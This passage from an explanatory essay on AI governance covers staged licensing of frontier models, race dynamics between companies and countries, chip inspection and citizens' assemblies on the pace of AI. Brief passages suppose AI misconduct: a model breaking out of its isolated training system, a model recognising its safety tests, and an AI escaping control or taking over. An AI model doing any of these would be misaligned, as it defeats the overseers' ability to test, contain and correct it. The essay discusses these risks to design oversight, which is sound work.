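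Anthropic originally promised to pause if certain conditions were met, but later dropped that promise. A legislature could prevent a developer from dropping such a commitment by writing it into law. It would also have to decide who tests whether the conditions have been met, because a developer that sets and marks its own test can delay the pause for as long as it likes.

### What should expire?

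A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This guards against emergency powers that outlast the emergency, but legislators may let a useful law lapse or renew another out of habit. The American ban on many semi-automatic weapons expired in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. By contrast, Congress has repeatedly renewed a clause, first passed in 2015, that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials involving embryos with heritable genetic changes.

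If a harm would be irreversible, a restriction meant to prevent it should not end merely because the legislature is deadlocked, since opponents could then end it just by preventing a vote. A law could set different defaults for its different parts. A company's permission to train or release a model would expire unless the agency renewed it, which favours caution when officials are unsure. The agency's most intrusive powers, such as searching private premises, would expire unless legislators renewed them, perhaps by a larger majority each time, as Ackerman proposed. The main prohibition would continue by default, but the legislature would have to hold a public vote on it every two years.

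Any later majority could repeal a ban, but repeal would come too late for patients who had died in the meantime.

### One model under a staged licence

Staged permission applies the same reasoning to a single model. The imaginary American company from the previous section starts planning its model in January 2028. The table sets out one possible licence for that model, combining features of the Sanders and Casar bill with the stages of a drug trial.

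| Stage | Evidence the company provides | Who may stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Plan, January | Amount of computing, security against theft, planned tests, and the results that would make it stop | The agency can refuse permission |
| Training, from March | Test results and incident records after each quarter of the training | An inspector can halt training for 72 hours; the agency can extend the halt |
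| Internal use, from August | Outside tests of escape and deception, and a drill in which staff shut down every copy | The inspector or the agency |
| Limited release, November | Every near miss during internal use | The agency can withdraw permission |
| General release, February 2029 | Reports of harm from the first customers | The agency, which must renew permission every year |
| Publication of the weights | Evidence that the model is safe even after users remove its safeguards | The agency can refuse, and the legislature must also consent |

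Suppose tests in May, halfway through training, show that the model can break out of the kind of isolated system the company is training it in. The inspector halts the run. Within 72 hours the agency must either extend the halt and publish its reasons or let training continue. It extends the halt. The company appeals to a court, but training does not resume during the appeal. The company then rebuilds the isolated system, outside testers using the model fail to break out of it, and the agency releases the next instalment of computing power in July. The halt delays training by about two months and moves the model's release to January 2029.

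If the agency misses a deadline under this licence, the company has to wait. Under the American drug law of 1938, and under OpenAI's proposal for federal testing, a company can go ahead if officials delay. Making companies wait is safer, but it lets a slow or hostile agency stop an entire industry by doing nothing. A company should therefore be able to ask a court to order a decision. Licence fees could pay for enough staff, as drug companies' fees have helped to do at the Food and Drug Administration since 1992. But an agency may hesitate to refuse the companies that fund it.

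Additional reviews help only if they can catch different faults. If three reviews each caught half of all dangerous models, and their mistakes were independent, one dangerous model in eight would get through. If a model could recognise all three sets of tests, or if all the reviewers relied on the company's own data, half might get through. An agency could reduce this risk by giving each review to a different team and letting one team examine the model's internal workings while another studies its behaviour.

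The agency could revoke any of these permissions except the one to publish the weights, so a decision to publish needs stronger evidence and a more directly accountable decision maker.

A licence would also protect companies that already have one from new competitors, which is LeCun's worry about regulatory capture. A high threshold and published criteria would reduce this problem, but a small company that wanted to build a frontier model would still need legal help to get a licence.

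### Would rivals race ahead?

Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Roll Call reports that Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

Within the United States, a law would solve much of the problem by binding every company at once. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for companies to coordinate the pace of progress, and for embedded evaluators and global cooperation. But antitrust law forbids many agreements between competitors to limit production, so even a voluntary pause might need help from Congress.

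An American law would not bind developers in China. Epoch AI has estimated that Chinese models trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average after 2023. If Chinese developers kept going at the same speed, a six-month pause would use up most of that lead, and an open-ended one all of it.

How much this matters depends on what the winner gets. In the earlier example, using a risky technology at once was worth 5 to a country, while waiting was worth 9 if its rival waited too and −5 if the rival did not. A country therefore gains nothing by breaking an agreement to wait if its rival keeps to it, because 9 is more than 5. But waiting is the better choice only if the country thinks there is more than about a 71 per cent chance that its rival is waiting too.

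Now suppose that being the only user brings a lasting advantage worth another 6. A country that cheats gets 11, which is more than 9, so each will go ahead whatever it expects the other to do, and both will end up with 5. To prevent this, an agreement would need both a way to detect cheating and a penalty for it. Trump's remark describes a contest of this kind. Sanders and Casar think a superintelligence would escape its makers' control, so there would be no lasting advantage to win. The race objection is therefore partly a disagreement about whether anybody could control a superintelligence.

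### Could inspectors detect cheating?

Training a frontier model takes many specialised chips, which inspectors can count. Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that chips should occasionally save a record of the model they are training. Inspectors could then examine a random sample of chips and compare their records with what the developer had declared. If a country declared a million chips and secretly used 10,000 of them for a forbidden run, inspectors who examined 300 chips at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 10,000.

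This would not reveal chips the country had never declared. Governments could look for those by tracking sales, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. The data-centre bill would restrict exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, giving other governments a reason to pass such laws. But smugglers already move chips across borders, China is developing its own, and better methods reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Chip controls can give governments time to reach an agreement, but they will probably get weaker every year.

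In remarks published in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar compares an agreement on superintelligence with those of the Cold War. The Cold War record supports him only where governments accepted inspection. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections, but secretly ran a huge germ weapons programme. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's bases and destroyed almost 2,700 missiles. AI inspectors would have a harder job because an AI model, unlike a missile, can be copied onto another computer.

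The US and Chinese governments share some interests. Neither would gain from an AI system that escaped its control, or from a pandemic that began in the other's territory. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, though they set up no way to verify compliance.

When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, called for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". The plan the United States announced on 25 September was more modest. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the governments would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue, with another exchange due by November. Neither step obliges anyone to slow down or admit inspectors. The channel could still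 help if AI agents from one country broke into computers in the other, because the victim's government would need to find out quickly whether anyone had ordered the attack.

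## What do citizens want, and could they set the pace of AI?

Americans have never voted on how fast companies should develop AI. The best evidence of what they want comes from opinion polls, local votes on data centres, and a few exercises in which ordinary people studied questions about AI before answering them. Most Americans say they want AI development to slow down. The evidence is much less clear on how much of a slowdown they would support, or what they would give up for it.

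### What the polls asked

In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64 per cent of American adults said the pace of AI development was too fast, 27 per cent about right and 8 per cent too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast". Eight in ten adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Only about half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

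People fear some AI risks more than others. In an October poll described in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction. In the same poll, 57 per cent said AI was bad for society, but 50 per cent said it was good for them personally.

Support for a pause or a ban depends heavily on the question asked. The table compares six American polls. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) reports the Wall Street Journal's result, and *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports the most recent one. Rethink Priorities is a research organisation, and the Future of Life Institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

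| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023, 20,810 adults | Support a six-month pause on some AI development? (The question said that over 1,000 technology leaders had called for one) | 69% yes |
| Rethink Priorities, spring 2023, 2,444 adults | Support such a pause? (The question described experts on both sides) | 51% yes, 25% no |
| Gallup, spring 2025, 3,128 adults | Keep rules on AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly? | 80% yes |
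| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025, 2,000 adults | When, if ever, should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% only once it is proven safe, or never |
| Wall Street Journal, autumn 2026 | Pause AI development and data-centre construction to put safeguards in place? | 63% yes |
| CBS News and YouGov, September 2026, 2,051 adults | Slow AI development, or stop it? | Most would slow it; very few would stop it completely |

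In 2023, support for a pause was 18 points lower when people heard that some experts opposed it. The two samples also differed, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. Gallup's respondents accepted slower development to get safety rules, which is a weaker position than wanting a slowdown for its own sake.

The Future of Life Institute's 64 per cent includes both people who would never allow superhuman AI and people who might allow it next year if it passed the right tests. The Wall Street Journal asked about two things at once, so someone who cared only about electricity bills could have answered yes.

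CBS News also found that most Americans think the United States must develop AI faster than China. Many people may hold this view and still want AI to slow down, but only if China slows down too. A better poll would ask separately about the United States slowing down alone and both countries slowing down together. It would also mention a drawback of slowing down, such as a two-year delay to new medicines.

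### What did voters decide about data centres?

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided dozens of local measures on data centres. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) counts 41, while *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (WOWO) counts 47. The totals may differ partly because some towns voted on several questions, such as Wilmington, Ohio, which had four. Voters approved restrictions in 40 of 41 cases, according to *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings before the city could approve large industrial projects (Engadget, *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*).

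About half of these measures were in Ohio, where data centres had become part of a wider argument about the cost of living. WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that residents also complained about water use and officials who kept projects secret. One organiser, Angela Huffman, told reporters that she did not oppose AI in general. Campaigners would be mistaken to treat the results as a vote against AI.

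Researchers writing in Talking Points Memo asked 1,000 American adults about data centres in August. Sixty-five per cent opposed having one in their community. When asked to explain their views in their own words, 28 per cent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent utility costs. Only 13 per cent expressed distrust of AI or the industry.

Some evidence points the other way. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed local data centres, while those who thought it would help society were more open to them. Data centres are one of the few parts of the AI industry that people can see and vote on, so some voters probably used the vote to object to the rest of the industry.

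Exit polls don't settle what citizens want from AI. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report that 23 per cent of voters in an NBC poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and 33 per cent called them a "major" factor. Engadget describes the same 56 per cent as people influenced by "AI and data centers". Voters worried about water bills and voters worried about extinction could have given the same answer. The economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy mattered more to voters than AI or data centres.

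The local votes also do little to control frontier AI. Most Ohio projects that already have permits will go ahead, according to WVXU, and companies can build elsewhere. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) mentions that Google has announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia. But voters in Piqua, Ohio, used a power that nobody has over an AI company when they removed three city commissioners who had approved a data centre for Meta.

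### What happens when people deliberate?

Polls and ballots record what people think when they have had little or no preparation. Researchers and companies have also run exercises that give people more information, more time or a chance to respond to one another.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked a roughly representative group of about 1,000 American adults to help write a constitution for an AI model. Such a constitution is a list of principles that a developer uses to train the model's behaviour. The participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes on them through Polis, an online tool that groups people by how they vote.

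Most statements got broad agreement. The organisers left out those that divided the two main groups, such as one that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Anthropic then trained one research model on the public's principles and another on its own. The two lists shared about half of their ideas. The models did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and the one trained on the public's principles was less biased on a test covering nine social categories. Participants voted on statements without discussing them, so the exercise could not show whether discussion changes people's minds.

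The public's clauses had a small effect on Anthropic's products. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company used one of the clauses to train a model it released.

In 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways of involving the public. One team asked 500 Americans what ChatGPT should consider when answering divisive questions, including one from a girl considering an abortion. Eighty-nine per cent thought the result was fair even if it did not favour their own values. Other teams found that people's opinions could change from day to day, which makes it hard to turn them into lasting rules. OpenAI later surveyed about 1,000 people in several countries and changed parts of its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It adopted some of the respondents' preferences and rejected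 or postponed others.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab runs forums that come closer to a real discussion. It surveys a representative sample of people, gives them balanced briefing material, lets them talk in small groups and question experts, and then surveys them again. Meta paid for a forum of this kind in 2023, with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants became somewhat more positive about AI's effects. Majorities accepted chatbots that act like humans or remember past conversations, as long as users know. Rose (2026) writes in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that these forums have since grown into a programme shared by several companies. Rose worked on them at Meta, so he is well informed about them but not an independent judge.

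Local governments have started their own exercises. Rose names a civic assembly on AI in Snohomish, Washington, and a series of panels in Utah. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* mentions another exercise, run by a member of South Korea's presidential council on AI.

The company exercises are weak evidence of how citizens would handle an irreversible decision, because they mainly concerned how chatbots should behave, which a company can change next month if people dislike it. In one 2023 exercise, however, the Collective Intelligence Project and OpenAI had about 1,000 Americans rank the risks of AI, and a prominent concern was relying too much on systems that people do not understand. But ranking risks is much easier than deciding how large a chance of catastrophe to accept.

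A global assembly on climate change is a better precedent for a decision of that size. In 2021, 100 people chosen by lot from around the world met online for 68 hours over eleven weeks and produced a declaration for the UN climate summit in Glasgow. The assembly showed that a global group chosen by lot can deliberate and agree on a text. Governments were free to ignore it, and there is little sign that it affected the negotiations.

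### How much power does a process transfer?

Ovadya and colleagues designed a scale, the Democracy Levels, to measure how much of a decision an organisation hands over to the public. They modelled it on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars, where control passes gradually from the driver to the machine. The table applies the scale to an invented case, a company's rules for releasing new models.

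| Level | Who decides the release rules |
|---|---|
| L0 | The company alone |
| L1 | The company, after asking a citizens' group for advice |
| L2 | A citizens' group writes the rules, which take effect unless the company rejects them by a procedure it announced in advance |
| L3 | A citizens' group, and the company cannot veto its decision |
| L4 | As at L3, and a new citizens' group meets automatically whenever a model passes some threshold |
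| L5 | Citizens' bodies also decide when and how such groups meet |

Anthropic's constitution exercise and Meta's forums both reached L1 on this scale. Anthropic could have reached L2 by announcing beforehand how it would decide which of the public's principles to accept.

A process can reach a high level without being representative. Meta's Oversight Board, a group of experts who review the company's decisions to remove posts, reaches L4 for individual posts because Meta must follow its rulings. But the public does not choose its members, and Meta did not design the board to represent the public.

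The level also does not show who holds the remaining power. The Cambridge review board would be at L1, like Meta's forum, but it advised an elected council, while the forum advised a company that voters cannot remove. Ovadya and colleagues therefore assess accountability separately, along with how well informed and representative the participants are. They warn that giving a poorly designed process more power can bind everyone to a bad decision. This risk matters most when the decision is irreversible.

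They think the case for handing over a decision is strongest when the decision affects outsiders who cannot easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify consulting them. A company's choice of safety standards for releasing its most capable models meets these conditions.

### Is the AI race a stag hunt?

Even if the public wanted a slower pace, companies would still worry that their rivals would keep going. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), an essay Landemore wrote with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, describes two connected races, one among American companies and one between the United States and China. The companies use the second race as an excuse for the first, because they can always say that China will win if they slow down.

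Landemore and Tang think the AI race is a stag hunt, a game based on a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, which is a smaller but certain meal, and then the stag escapes. Every hunter prefers the stag and leaves only if he expects someone else to leave first. In this comparison, the stag is a slower pace that gives everyone time to make AI safe, and the hare is a temporary lead. Many people instead think of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

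Imagine five companies deciding whether to slow down. The table shows the value of each choice to one of them, in invented units.

| | All four rivals slow down | At least one rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The company slows down | 4 | 0 |
| The company races | 3 | 2 |

If all the others slow down, a company has no reason to race, because racing would give it a payoff of 3 instead of 4. If any other company is already racing, it should race too, because it would get 2 instead of 0. Five companies that would all prefer to slow down can therefore keep racing because none of them trusts the others to slow down.

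Slowing down is the better choice only if the company sees more than a two-thirds chance that all four rivals will do the same. This requires a great deal of trust. If each rival is 90 per cent likely to keep its word, and they decide independently, the chance that all four will do so is just under 66 per cent, so the company should race. At 95 per cent each, the chance is 81 per cent, and the company should slow down.

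Landemore and Tang conclude that the companies and countries need assurance more than they need a world government to force them. Assurance requires a way to verify what each side is doing and a witness every side believes. The evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could not reassure a rival, because the companies would hire them and set their standards.

A good witness could also reduce how much a company loses by wrongly trusting the others. Suppose the witness warns of cheating early enough for a company that had slowed down to catch up, so that its result when others cheat is 1.5 instead of 0. The company should then slow down if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the others will too.

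As in the earlier example of two countries, trust is not enough if a country gains more by racing alone than by slowing down together with the other. Early detection might still help by shortening the cheating country's lead enough to make slowing down together the better choice again. But if a lead of a few weeks could bring a permanent advantage, detection would come too late. Whether AI is a stag hunt therefore depends on how long a lead lasts, which nobody knows, and on what governments believe about it.

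Critics also doubt that anyone could verify a slowdown in China. *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, from the strongly partisan newsletter The Dossier, argues that satellites cannot detect AI progress as they can detect gases, so an agreement would slow down only the United States. This goes too far, because inspectors can count chips, though anyone vouching for compliance could confirm only what the inspectors are able to see.

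### A global assembly as the witness

Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly, a body of people chosen by lot who hear evidence and deliberate. It would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. Its members would not own shares in a company or have careers in a ministry, so every side might trust them more than it trusts a rival's experts. Because ordinary citizens could not inspect a data centre themselves, in practice they would be more like a jury, hearing evidence from evaluators and deciding whether companies had kept to the agreed pace.

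If the seats matched each country's share of world population, an assembly of 100 would have about 18 members from India, 17 from China and 4 from the United States. Congress might not accept limits on American companies from a body with four American members. The Chinese members could also face pressure from their government, and other countries would have no way of knowing whether they spoke freely. Secret ballots would help a little. The assembly could still be useful, but these problems weaken the claim that the American and Chinese governments would both trust what it reports.

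Nobody has the authority to create such a body. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* suggests that the heads of AI companies may be better placed than elected leaders to organise a global deliberation. That might be quicker, but an assembly that depended on them for money and information would hardly be independent.

Citizens could also deliberate on AI through the United Nations. The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to make community assemblies and global deliberation part of international AI governance. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the organisers of the Global Citizens' Assembly. In July 2026 the campaign published recommendations for the next UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and in September it began designing a toolkit for communities that want to hold their own assemblies. So far the campaign can only ask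 governments to listen, because the UN dialogue cannot make any company slow down.

### A hundred citizens and the power to buy

The legal scholar Kevin Frazier has proposed a national body that would not need a treaty. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, describes a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 Americans, chosen at random to represent the country and serving for two years. It would work as follows:

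1. Members spend three months learning about AI and about how constitutions shape a model's behaviour. Experts from government and industry prepare the material, and CAISI, the federal testing centre, checks it.
2. AI companies, research organisations and members of the public submit constitutions. A submission from the public needs 100,000 signatures.
3. CAISI analyses the submissions for gaps and risks, but does not choose between them.
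4. The council selects three constitutions, which stay in place for two years.
5. Federal agencies buy AI models only from companies that have trained them on one of the three.
6. If AI changes so much that a constitution no longer works, CAISI can call the council back to amend it.

Companies would not be legally required to take part, but any that refused would lose their federal contracts. Frazier expects few to refuse. He also thinks other large customers would come to prefer models that meet the same standard.

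The council would have more power than any of the company-run exercises. Its choice would bind federal buyers, and it would meet on a regular schedule rather than at a company's invitation, so it seems close to L4 for government purchases. Companies would still decide about the models they sell to everyone else or use themselves.

That limit is serious for the dangers considered here. A constitution describes how a model should behave, but it doesn't determine whether a company may train a stronger one. A company could also train one version for the government and another for its own research. A rule about government purchases might not have covered the internal test that led to the Hugging Face attack. Frazier's council is therefore better suited to giving the public a say over the values of everyday AI than to setting the pace of frontier AI.

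### Too slow, badly briefed and easy to ignore?

The French Citizens' Convention for Climate, made up of 150 people chosen by lot, took nine months to produce 149 proposals in 2019 and 2020. At the four-month doubling rate, the length of tasks that AI can do would grow almost fivefold in nine months. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, now a member of OpenAI's board, warning of "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover within six to twelve months. If he is right, an assembly that first has to be designed, funded and recruited could report too late.

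Deliberation can be faster than this. In 2024, Taiwan's government sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen people and selected about 450 of them to discuss fraudulent online advertisements that used fake videos of celebrities. They met online in groups of ten for a day, and parliament passed a law that summer. The subject was unusually easy to agree on because almost nobody supports fraud.

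Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late* quotes Landemore's suggestion of working in stages. AI would first summarise comments from a very large number of people, and smaller groups would then check and improve the summary. National assemblies, and finally a global one, could revise the result "as time allows". This would produce an early answer, but from the least reliable stage. Noema's essay on everyday people points out that AI summarisers have values of their own, and a company whose model summarised the public's views on AI would have an obvious interest in the result.

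*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers a better answer to the slowness of assemblies. It argues that assemblies are good at judging what a society values and how much risk it should bear, neither of which requires diagnosing an urgent technical fault. An assembly could decide in advance which test results should stop a training run, and an inspector could then apply the rule within hours. The assembly would need to meet again only when the tests or the public's tolerance for risk changed.

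Citizens would still depend on experts to tell them what the tests mean, and whoever prepares the briefings can influence the result. In Frazier's plan, much of this work would fall to CAISI. Kornbluh notes that CAISI has been renamed twice and is still part of the Commerce Department. A president who opposed any slowdown could appoint people who leave out inconvenient evidence. Companies would also help write the material, and they have an interest in the outcome.

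Citizens can guard against slanted briefings by choosing some of their own witnesses and making rival experts answer each other, as the Cambridge review board did. Organisers could also split the citizens into two groups, have a different team brief each, and compare their conclusions. If the groups disagreed sharply, the briefings would probably be the cause, and nobody should treat either conclusion as the public's considered view.

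An assembly can do all of this well and still be ignored. President Macron promised to pass on the French convention's proposals "without filter", then rejected three of them, and parliament weakened others. Ireland did better by giving voters the final say. In 2017, an assembly of 99 citizens with no binding power recommended a much more liberal abortion law. Parliament put the issue to a referendum, which passed in 2018 with 66 per cent of the vote.

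A referendum gives everyone a say, but it takes time and most voters will not have heard the evidence. For irreversible decisions, a legislature could instead give a citizens' assembly a limited power to delay. If the assembly found that a company had not met the agreed standard, the company would have to wait for, say, six months while elected representatives decided what to do. The assembly could not authorise anything dangerous, so a mistake would cause a delay but could be corrected. The delay might itself do harm, which is a reason to keep it short.

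### Are the company exercises just market research?

Companies have commercial reasons to ask people how chatbots should talk to them. Meta's forum asked whether chatbots should remember past conversations, which is also useful to know when planning a new product. Meta chose the subject and could use the answers as it liked. None of the exercises described above let participants decide whether to build a more powerful model.

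The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* introduces several essays on this problem. Two contributors warn that online consultations can attract many participants without giving them any real influence. Others criticise using AI to simulate citizens' opinions. A simulation would be cheaper than a forum, but simulated citizens cannot object when a company misrepresents them.

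Ovadya and colleagues reply that governments cannot do everything. Companies know more about their own systems and can act faster than legislators, so experiments inside companies may teach governments how to run good public processes. The paper's scale also makes it harder for a company to exaggerate, because anyone can ask what level an exercise reached. Several of the paper's authors have an interest in these exercises succeeding, since they work for organisations that promote or run them, and two work at Meta. The paper nevertheless gave Meta's forums a low rating.

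Before consulting the public, a company should publish the question, the decision it will affect and the conditions under which the company will reject the result. This would distinguish public oversight from market research, because people have no control over a release that would go ahead whatever they said.

### Would voters block progress?

Many technologists fear that voters with real power over AI would stop it. Voters approved restrictions in nearly all of the data-centre votes, which seems to support this fear. A country that gave its citizens a veto over AI might miss out on medicines and economic growth, and could fall behind a country that did not.

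But a national vote on AI would concern a wider range of benefits and drawbacks than the votes in those towns did. A data centre brings its neighbours noise and possibly higher bills, while most of the benefits go to people elsewhere, so it is not surprising that the neighbours said no. They might have voted differently if the company had offered to pay their electricity bills.

People seem less hostile to AI as a whole. Very few respondents to the CBS News poll wanted to stop it completely, and participants in Meta's forum became more positive as they learned more. The Cambridge review board also preferred extra safeguards to a ban. These cases suggest that informed citizens often prefer conditions to bans, although Meta's forum considered consumer products rather than catastrophic risks.

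An assembly might also be too permissive. Half of Americans think AI is good for them personally, and someone who enjoys using a chatbot may not give enough weight to a remote danger. Expert witnesses from AI companies may be more charming and better prepared than their critics. Too much permissiveness could be worse than too much caution when a decision cannot be reversed, although the risk of too much caution gets more attention.

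Sometimes blocking a project is the right decision. If citizens heard good evidence from both sides and still refused to accept a small chance of extinction in return for faster growth, that would not mean they had misunderstood the question. Altman said in an interview quoted by Austin that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits. He may be right that the trade is worth making, but he is proposing it on behalf of people who have not agreed to it.
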